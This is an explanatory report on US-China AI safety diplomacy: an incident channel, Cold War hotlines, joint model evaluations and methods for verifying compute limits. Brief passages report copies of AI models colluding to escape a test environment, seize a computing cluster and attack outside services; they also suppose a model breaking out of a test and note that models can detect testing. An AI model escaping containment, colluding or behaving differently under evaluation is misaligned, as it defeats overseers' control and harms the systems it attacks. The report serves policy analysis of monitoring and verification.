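| What counts as an incident? | Not defined | A malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
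| Who sends and answers messages? | Not named | The State Department with CAISI, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration |
| What do the messages contain? | Not specified | Technical facts, without intelligence or accusations about who was responsible |
| What must the other side do? | Not specified | Nothing enforceable, since the channel would be voluntary |

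The attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 would have been hard to classify under Karson and Koh's definition, because the hacking tool was reportedly Chinese but nobody had publicly established who was using it. A wave of bank breaches might qualify as misuse that needed an urgent response. But Karson and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial attacks by a state, and a government may not know in the first hours whether it is dealing with one.

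If the threshold for reporting is low, officials will exchange frequent warnings about minor failures, and each government will learn a good deal about how carefully the other's companies work. But officials will also have more chances to embarrass themselves, so they may stop reporting. A high threshold protects secrets better but leaves the line unused for years, so nobody knows whether it works.

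Governments also can't report what they don't know. Karson and Koh say that neither the United States nor China has a well-developed system for collecting incident reports at home. If a Chinese company's model broke out of a test and the company didn't report it, Beijing would have nothing to pass on. An American analyst might then wrongly conclude from Beijing's silence that nothing had happened, even though Chinese officials had not lied.

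A warning may also be false. A government could describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction to avoid retaliation. The receiving government would find this explanation more credible if the message included technical details it could check at once, such as the addresses of the computers involved or a way to recognise the malicious program. Those details would also be the most useful for defence and would reveal the most about the sender's systems.

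### What earlier hotlines carried

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was really a teleprinter. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, during which American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The line proved useful in June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, Soviet forces could see aircraft leaving American carriers but could not see why. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack.

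Leaders could also send false statements over the hotline. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help against outside interference, and Carter told the American public that this was untrue.

Governments made separate rules for accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement did not cover civilian reactors. When one exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation more than two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention on warnings about nuclear accidents. It lists what a warning must contain, including the time, the place and the known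 or likely cause, but the 2026 agreement on AI has no such list.

The hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. According to Karson and Koh, American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. China did not use it when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

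The equipment worked in these cases, but nobody in Beijing wanted to answer or had permission to. Chinese analysts have long argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese officials may also wait to answer until the leadership has decided on a position. Unanswered or delayed calls would be dangerous in a crisis involving AI. A 2024 Lawfare article described two hypothetical crises. In one, an American drone swarm malfunctions in the South China Sea. In the other, an AI system in a third country starts accumulating money and probing critical infrastructure, and the two governments might have only minutes to act.

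Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the channel, partly because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. They also want officials to use it regularly for routine exchanges. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. If a Chinese office answered a test message every Monday but failed to reply during an incident, US officials would at least know that the silence was unusual. At the September summit, the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a drone ran out of control, officials would more likely use that military line than a civilian one.

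### Reasons to distrust the talks

American sceptics worry that Beijing will use talks on AI safety to get better chips. The Chinese delegation in Geneva gave them some reason to worry, and Karson and Koh acknowledge that China has asked for concessions before joining other channels. Singer supports the talks but thinks Washington should reject any deal that trades "chips for safety".

So far there is little sign of such a trade. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, but the meeting went ahead. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. This is only one episode, and Beijing may raise chip access again in Miami, where it can bargain over tariffs at the same time. Karson and Koh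 think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, because neither could then suspend the channel to win concessions without harming itself.

Talks can also take the place of action. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, calls the September summit a possible "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony. He criticises Washington as much as Beijing. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so an occasional meeting about risk suited him. A government that is behind may also like such meetings, if the prospect of another one makes its rival hesitate over new sanctions. Two announced meetings about AI in four months would be modest progress, but sceptics can fairly ask what either side has had to give up.

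The third worry is that Chinese officials will learn more than they reveal. An American expert who explains how a laboratory tests for dangerous abilities may also show where the tests are weak. Singer proposes agreeing in advance what to leave out. The two sides could discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data, or specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. He also wants the US government to prepare with AI companies, which know best what would give away their secrets. His approach seems right, although it limits what Chu hoped to gain, because neither side will learn much about the other's vulnerabilities if each removes everything sensitive.

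### Why Beijing says it wants to talk

China publicly justifies the talks by saying that both countries face the same dangers. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's risks. After the September summit, Beijing described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China also objects to being left out. When reporters asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed circles, Yicai reported.

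These statements are easy to make, so American analysts should give more weight to what Chinese officials tell each other to do. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has repeatedly told officials to build systems for warning and response. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that a working group on technical standards for AI safety has started under Zhou Bowen, head of Shanghai AI Lab. Singer adds that the lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Beijing would have little reason to do all this just to impress American negotiators.

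Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and other commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may see American offers of transparency as a sign of weakness and wait for better ones.

### Unofficial meetings

The two governments learn much of what they know about each other's thinking through people who hold no office. In a Track 2 dialogue, academics, former officials and company staff from each country meet but do not negotiate for their governments. They can try out ideas that would seem like concessions if an official mentioned them. Many talk to serving officials before and after the meetings.

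Some of these contacts have outlasted several changes in official relations. The American researcher R. David Edelman has taken part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The dialogue therefore began well before the official talks of 2024 and continued through the gap that followed. Participants who have known each other that long can notice when a colleague changes the subject or suddenly takes an old risk seriously.

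Visiting experts also share methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a visit in which American experts presented a system for detecting early signs that developers are losing control of an AI model. The system borrows from the way intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. The visitors spoke at conferences in Shanghai and Beijing, but they had some of their most substantive conversations with officials, researchers and company representatives in corridors and over meals. A Chinese official who heard the presentation would know what some Americans think a warning should look like, which could help the two governments decide what to send through the incident channel.

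Such conversations can also reveal attitudes that official statements leave out. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts meetings with Communist Party advisers and AI laboratory directors. One counterpart in Beijing, on being told that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear cooperation, replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The reply suggests that at least one well-placed person in Beijing associates Cold War arms control with the losing side, whereas Americans tend to cite it as a success that AI diplomacy should copy.

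One remark is weak evidence of government policy, however. Chinese participants may be repeating an approved line, expressing a private view or guessing what their leaders think, and an American listener often can't tell which. Chinese listeners can misjudge Americans too, since a former official may sound more authoritative than he is. In May 2026 a speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion tried to work out how the Communist Party had reacted to Mythos Preview, and had heard different things from different people.

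## Technical exchanges between scientists and testing institutes

A Chinese diplomat can tell an American one that China tests its models for dangerous hacking skills. An engineer would ask how many times the testers let a model attempt each task, because the number of attempts can determine the result. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, a team that lets it try once has a 20 percent chance of discovering the skill, while a team that lets it try ten times has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both teams could describe their tests honestly, but the first would probably report that the model was harmless.

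Specialists who take part in these exchanges learn how competent the other side's testers are and whether both sides define a risk in the same way. They may also hear about failures that no government would announce, such as a safeguard that worked in the laboratory but failed in use. Agreeing on vocabulary also takes work. An unofficial US-China dialogue that involves Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has produced three reports on AI terminology alone.

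### What crosses the border

The simplest exchange is to compare methods. Each side explains how it chooses tasks, writes prompts and marks answers, without sharing its models, questions or results. In July 2026, ten governments' institutes published a shared guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to mark every model's answers in the same way, but to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. Two institutes that disagreed about this could give the same model quite different scores. Comparing methods takes few resources and carries little risk, but each side learns only what the other says it does.

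American and Chinese testers can also run the same test on their own countries' models and swap the scores, which means sharing the questions but not the models. Each side has to trust the other's scores, although Americans could repeat the test on any Chinese model with open weights. Sharing the questions can spoil the test, because developers who have seen them can train a model to answer them.

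In a joint exercise, several teams test the same models with the same software and go through the results together. Teams share far more information across borders this way, including code, tasks and full records of what the models did. If the models are not public, somebody also has to give the other teams access.

Shared incident analysis starts after something has gone wrong. According to the Institute for Progress, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July 2026 to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. Engineers could tell foreign colleagues the order of events, which safeguard failed and what first alerted the staff, without revealing the models, the network's layout or the attack code. Unlike a warning through the incident channel, such an account can wait until the engineers understand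 the failure. Public databases are a poor substitute because they rely on news reports, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

### Joint tests by national institutes

The network behind the shared guide began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member and has not taken part in any of the network's three joint tests.

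The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept on a single model. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Singapore, Japan and Britain led it and does not list the United States among the participants.

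The third exercise tested models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without naming the models. In the part Singapore led, two models faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agent could pass by refusing a criminal request, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or asking for clarification before sending private data. The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14 to 35 percent.

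These rates include failures caused by incompetence as well as unsafe behavior. An agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so most of the differences between languages mean little.

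The exercise revealed more about testing than about the models. The institutes had two other models mark the agents' behaviour and compared the results with human annotators' marks. One model's marks differed from the humans' on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. In one case the models did not flag a request to move money out of stolen accounts. Both usually marked more leniently than the humans, but in Mandarin they marked more strictly. If an American and a Chinese institute each relied on automated marking in its own language, they could find a difference in safety that came partly from the marking. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

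Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking tests on two open models, giving them ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level puzzles and 79 easier ones. Changing the prompts or removing individual tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could produce hardly helped. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. For 57 percent of the easier puzzles, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The figure for the other model was 49 percent. With only one attempt per puzzle, testers would have overestimated or underestimated the models' ability on many of them.

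The United States was also absent from this exercise, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written. It has remained active in the network's discussions. NIST (2026) described CAISI's role there as advocating for American interests and high-quality measurement.

### China's testing bodies

American testers who wanted to work with Chinese ones would first have to choose a counterpart. The official candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts it among national AI safety institutes but identifies obstacles to its gaining influence. The association brings together existing institutions, and its visible work has mostly been meetings with foreigners. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on evaluation, standards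 and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

Shanghai AI Lab has published much more about its testing. Its first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), included biological and chemical tests by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and cited the British institute's testing software, Inspect. A 2026 version of the report covers hacking, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI agents that change in harmful ways as they extend their own memory and tools. American companies test for much the same things, so the two sides at least have similar concerns. Anthropic's Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his company's, which is encouraging, but nobody has published a side-by-side comparison.

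CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, is closer to the regulators and less open. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium risk and four lower, but anonymized most of the detailed results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. Outsiders therefore know that a state-linked Chinese tester found serious problems in Chinese models, but not which models had them. A CAISI engineer with a copy of the method could probably identify those models by running it on the same open-weight models.

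New AI testing bodies keep appearing in China. Beijing opened a testing centre for data and AI security in March 2026, and in May the national computer emergency team announced an AI security testing initiative under the guidance of several agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own set of tests, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In November, staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai published a risk management framework for open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Z.ai had reported very little about GLM-5.2's safety, so its part in writing the framework is a step forward, though a framework is only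 a plan for testing.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues assessed which kinds of technical AI safety work would be suitable for cooperation between rivals. They asked whether cooperating might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. The table gives their ratings.

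| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols, such as a format for incident reports | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
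| Shared infrastructure, such as computers for research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

A large group of researchers judged that protocols and verification research are easier places to start than evaluations and infrastructure. Protocols mostly write down what everybody already knows. Verification research can be limited to checking claims whose content both sides know in advance, although designing equipment to check chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips. Evaluations in biology or hacking draw on specialist knowledge, and shared computers could be put to other uses. The researchers' ratings cover only the risks of cooperation and not how much each side would learn, which for protocols is often very little. Washington and Beijing have meanwhile started with evaluations, one of the harder areas, since Bessent expected them to use their official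 dialogue to exchange practices for testing models before release.

The usual objection to such exchanges is that they would teach a rival to build stronger models. This is a serious concern for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A tester who explains an equally good trick to a rival may improve the rival's next model. A good test of a dangerous skill can also help someone trying to create that skill measure their progress. Even methods meant to make models safer can make them more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, also makes models more useful.

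The objection is much weaker for information about how many attempts a tester should allow, how to define an incident or how automated marking goes wrong, because this helps a government judge a model but does little to improve one. It is also weak for anything already published. Anyone in Beijing can read the section on elicitation in the network's guide, so only unpublished techniques are worth guarding.

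Singer, one of Bucknall's co-authors, draws roughly the same line, proposing to discuss how test teams are organised but not the prompts they use. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute reached a similar view about what testers should publish, favouring openness about a test's purpose and method but secrecy about weapons-related and hacking questions and ways round a model's safeguards.

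Some proposals go beyond exchanges to joint rules. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, which it fears could follow if companies automate their own research. National institutes would work on similar guidelines and on the skills needed for verification. A report by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body close to the Cyberspace Administration, proposed shared evaluation tools, testing platforms and cross-border early warning, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The report also suggested emergency protocols under which developers would suspend risky experiments. Because the two proposals overlap most on testing, a shared testing method is a more realistic first step than shared emergency protocols.

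### The nuclear tests of 1988

American and Soviet scientists once had to settle a similar argument about measurement, which *Test ban compliance* describes. In 1974 their governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. More than a decade later the United States had still not ratified it, because the Reagan administration thought that distant seismic stations could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. To work out the size of an explosion, a seismologist has to know how well the local rock carries shock waves. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the rock at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, so a formula based on American tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

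The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushed it from the bottom up. Instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened, which gave the speed of the wave. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that larger explosions produce faster shock waves. The method was more intrusive than seismology because foreign technicians had to work close to the bomb before the test.

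Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 and agreed to try the methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. On 17 August 1988 both sides measured an American explosion in Nevada (Reagan Library, 1988), and on 14 September they measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. President Reagan, whose government favored CORRTEX, said the experiments had shown that it was effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiment also helped seismologists, who could now compare readings from each side's seismic stations with an on-site measurement of the same explosion.

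The two governments accepted both methods in a new protocol in June 1990. For any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion on site or use seismic stations inside the testing country. The treaty entered into force that December, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American teams never used the new rules there.

AI testers would have a harder job than the scientists of 1988, who had a signed treaty, a limit of 150 kilotons and a well-defined quantity to measure. No government has agreed to a limit on how dangerous a model may be or a unit for measuring that danger. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which could affect the results, whereas observers do not change the size of an explosion. Test results can become outdated, unlike the size of a past explosion, because developers update models after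 release and users discover new abilities in them. Learning to read a CORRTEX cable did not bring a Soviet physicist closer to building a better bomb, but learning a new elicitation method may bring a tester closer to building a better model.

Calibrating on a shared object would still work, and open-weight models make it easy. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could each test GLM-5.2 with their own methods, without access to each other's computers, and then compare scores. Because the model would be the same, any difference in scores would come from the testers. Each side would then know how to interpret the other's results for models it cannot test itself, provided the other side reports them honestly.

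## Checks carried out by agreement

Comparing test methods helps two governments interpret each other's results, but there is nothing to verify until one of them makes a promise. The United States and China have made no promise about AI training that inspectors could check. To see what such checks would involve, suppose each promises that its developers will give the other government 30 days' notice before starting any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

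The rule would have to add up all the training that goes into a model, because a developer could otherwise split one large run into two smaller ones and call the second fine-tuning. It would also have to list the types of chip that count. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could break such a rule with consumer graphics cards. Even perfect compliance would show only that developers had announced their large runs. Baker and colleagues point out that whether a technical limit reduces the danger is a separate question.

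### Declaring and counting the chips

Each government would begin by declaring where its data centres are and how many chips of each type they hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already collects similar lists. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) explains that a nuclear site reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its material, and any changes since the last report. A data centre would instead list its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because no central body exists to demand the lists. Two countries could exchange lists without such a body.

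Inspectors would then visit the sites. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, since inspectors only need to enter the building, count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone taking chips away (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). In future, servers around the world might be used to estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, since replies from farther away take longer. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device reply in its place.

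Suppose the inspectors find 20,000 chips at a site, as declared, each as fast as an H100 and running at 40 percent utilisation. The site would need 145 days to reach the limit. In chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), the sums are:

Needed for a run at the limit = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

Available in a year = 20,000 × 8,760 ≈ 175 million

The operator keeps a log of what the chips did. If the inspectors can confirm a little over 60 percent of the hours in the log, the unconfirmed hours are too few for a secret run above the limit. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

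Accounting for chip-hours is much harder for a whole country. China's official 2025 chip total, equivalent to about 790,000 H100s, could supply 6.9 billion chip-hours a year. Inspectors would have to account for 99 percent of them to rule out a single secret run at the limit. This assumes that a country could cheat by combining spare hours at many sites. Harack and colleagues think planners should expect this to be possible with little loss of efficiency.

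### Watching the computers

Operators can falsify logs, so inspectors also need evidence from the machines, such as measurements of their electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, inference (running a finished model) and work unrelated to AI. The tests included training hidden in periods when the chip was supposedly serving customers, as a cheating operator might do. Readings from a data centre whose operator disguises its power use would be harder to interpret than readings from one chip on a test bench. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements alone could expose a well-resourced state. They think the method could work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then learn the pattern of power use that each kind of work produces on those machines.

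Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips used for inference (answering questions) mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, and only slow ones to the outside. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirmed in experiments that these limits affect training and inference differently. They would suit a data centre whose operator has promised to do no large-scale training, but not our example site, which may train freely below the agreed training limit and needs fast connections to do so.

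### Repeating part of the work

At such a site, inspectors could check the log by repeating some of the work. Say the developer declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes the 20,000 chips 116 days. Every hour, the developer saves a snapshot of the model weights and calculates its hash, a short string of characters. Changing the snapshot even slightly would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the snapshot from the hash. The developer also hashes its code and training data, and sends the inspectors each hash as soon as it is calculated. This commits the developer to one account of the run without revealing the weights, code or data.

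Later, the inspectors pick some hours at random. For each one, the developer must produce the snapshot, code and data that match the hashes. Computers that both sides trust then repeat that hour's training, which should produce the next snapshot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the researcher Yonadav Shavit with a version of this scheme in which software built into the chips saves the snapshots and a neutral cluster of computers does the checking.

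If 5 percent of the hourly records are false, 50 random samples have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 1 percent are false, the inspectors need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance. Repeating 50 hours of work by 20,000 chips would take a trusted cluster of 200 similar chips about seven months. But the chance of detection depends on the number of samples, not their length. If the developer saved a snapshot every minute instead of every hour, the cluster could check 50 samples in three and a half days, although the developer would have to store 60 times as many snapshots.

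The repeated result may not match the original exactly. Chips round numbers, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the answer slightly. *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact repetition is difficult in training systems tuned for speed. Its method and the one in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) both accept small differences. A generous tolerance prevents false alarms but makes cheating harder to detect.

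The two governments may also fail to agree on a computer that both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't need one. Devices called network taps hash the data passing through the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside, and both governments receive the hashes. When the inspecting government challenges a sample, each side repeats the work on its own computers inside the site, and they compare results. In an online discussion of the design, Cankaya suggested starting with checks on inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Our example rule is about training, so using this design to check it would have to wait for those methods.

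Recomputation would catch a developer who passed off training as customer service, invented records after the inspectors had chosen their samples, or ran code other than what it had declared. It can miss a developer whose records are true but incomplete. Suppose the chips could reach 50 percent utilisation, but the developer declares 40. It could finish the declared work in four-fifths of the time and spend the rest on a secret run, and every sample would still reproduce correctly. Over a year the site would gain 35 million chip-hours, so two such sites could together exceed the limit.

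To close this gap, inspectors would need to know how fast an efficient operator could have done the declared work. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Inspectors could also have the operator wipe the machines' memory to remove anything undeclared. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours on Nvidia's GB200 hardware, because disks are slow to overwrite, or 43 minutes if the disks are left out. An operator might tolerate regular 43-minute interruptions, but probably not day-long ones.

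### Looking for undeclared chips

None of these methods work on computers that the inspectors don't know about. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 7,900 H100s for a year, which is less than 1 percent of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. A higher limit would be easier to verify, because a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 79,000 chips for a year and one of 10²⁸ would need 790,000. But a limit that high would exempt many more models from notice.

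*AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, is more optimistic about hidden chips. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. That may be right about a long race, but 1 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips is still about 25 times as many as a run at our limit requires.

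Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread training over many sites. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors visit the chip factories to check their output. But chips made before the agreement could be anywhere, and a developer could rent computers in a country that had not signed it.

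Governments would also keep using satellites and intelligence agencies, and insiders might come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which paid three whistleblowers $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A government determined to cheat could stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing them regularly in person.

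### When a check fails

In Cankaya's design, a developer fails the check outright if it cannot produce the record for a sample, or if the record does not match its hash. If the record matches but repeating the work gives a different result, the cause may be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. If the two governments' computers give different results from each other, the first task is to find out which of them is wrong.

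Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest piece in a million failed by accident, three million checks a day would produce about three false alarms daily, or 1,100 a year. Treating every one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. If inspectors got used to ignoring them, a cheat could dismiss a real violation as a glitch.

The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate. They might repeat the check on other machines, then take more samples from the same hours, then inspect the site, and only then make an accusation. The suspected government might refuse one of these steps to protect an unrelated secret. The agreement could make refusal itself a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, since otherwise a guilty government would always refuse.

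Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. Cankaya borrows an argument from cryptography that cheats who need to stay hidden will hold back if the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds what they stand to gain. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, for example, the loss must be more than twice the gain. Deterrence works less well near a breakthrough, when a government might expect such a large advantage that it no longer minds being found out afterwards.

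### Four designs

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods. Five need little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or any forbidden use. Scher and Thiergart organise their mechanisms around three goals: locating the chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that a safety test used the right model.

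Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. An Oxford report by Harack and colleagues outlines a scheme that would put special monitoring hardware in every data centre and analyse the results in a separate data centre that both sides verify.

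| Design | Main assumptions | Readiness | Admitted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | States will try to hide data centres and training runs | Established methods such as inspections exist; chip-based ones need research | Inspections are intrusive, and no method is foolproof |
| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political will; cheats have a state's resources | Inspections could start now; most other methods need years of research | Many small sites could train a model together; chip activity is hard to classify |
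| Baker and colleagues | Rules cover thousands of chips running for months; states will try to hide violations | Methods that rely on people are nearly ready; cheats could probably get round the technical ones for now | Nobody knows how well the methods that rely on people would work |
| Harack and colleagues | Training can be spread out; algorithms improve fast; armies and spies use AI, and rules may cover even their work | Not possible today for rules on data centres; possible after about five years of serious effort | Weapons and other mobile devices remain very hard to check |

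Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon, while Harack and colleagues say that rules on computation in data centres cannot be verified today. They differ mostly over access. Scher and Thiergart expect physical inspections to make up for missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues want a system that governments would accept even in their most secret facilities. An agreement that covered only commercial data centres could therefore start sooner.

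All four designs rest largely on expert judgement and on experience with other treaties. They are also not fully independent of one another, because Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the six layers.

### Adding layers

Several imperfect checks can work well together. Suppose a power meter, a recomputation check and a whistleblower programme would each catch half of all violations. If they fail independently, all three will miss a violation one time in eight:

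1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

If they always fail in the same cases, the three together catch only 50 percent, and the second and third add nothing.

The true figure will usually be in between. Say there is a one in five chance that the cheat has a trick that defeats all three checks, and that the checks otherwise fail independently. The combined chance of detection is then 0.8 × 87.5 = 70 percent. Using an undeclared data centre would defeat power meters, network taps and recomputation together, because inspectors use all three at declared sites. A whistleblower who works at the secret site could still expose it. Adding a whistleblower programme to a power meter may therefore help more than adding a second technical check, even if that check is better on its own.

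More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags an honest country 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so 14 percent of the time. Inspectors could require flags from two checks before making an accusation, but they would then miss more violations.

### Who inspects

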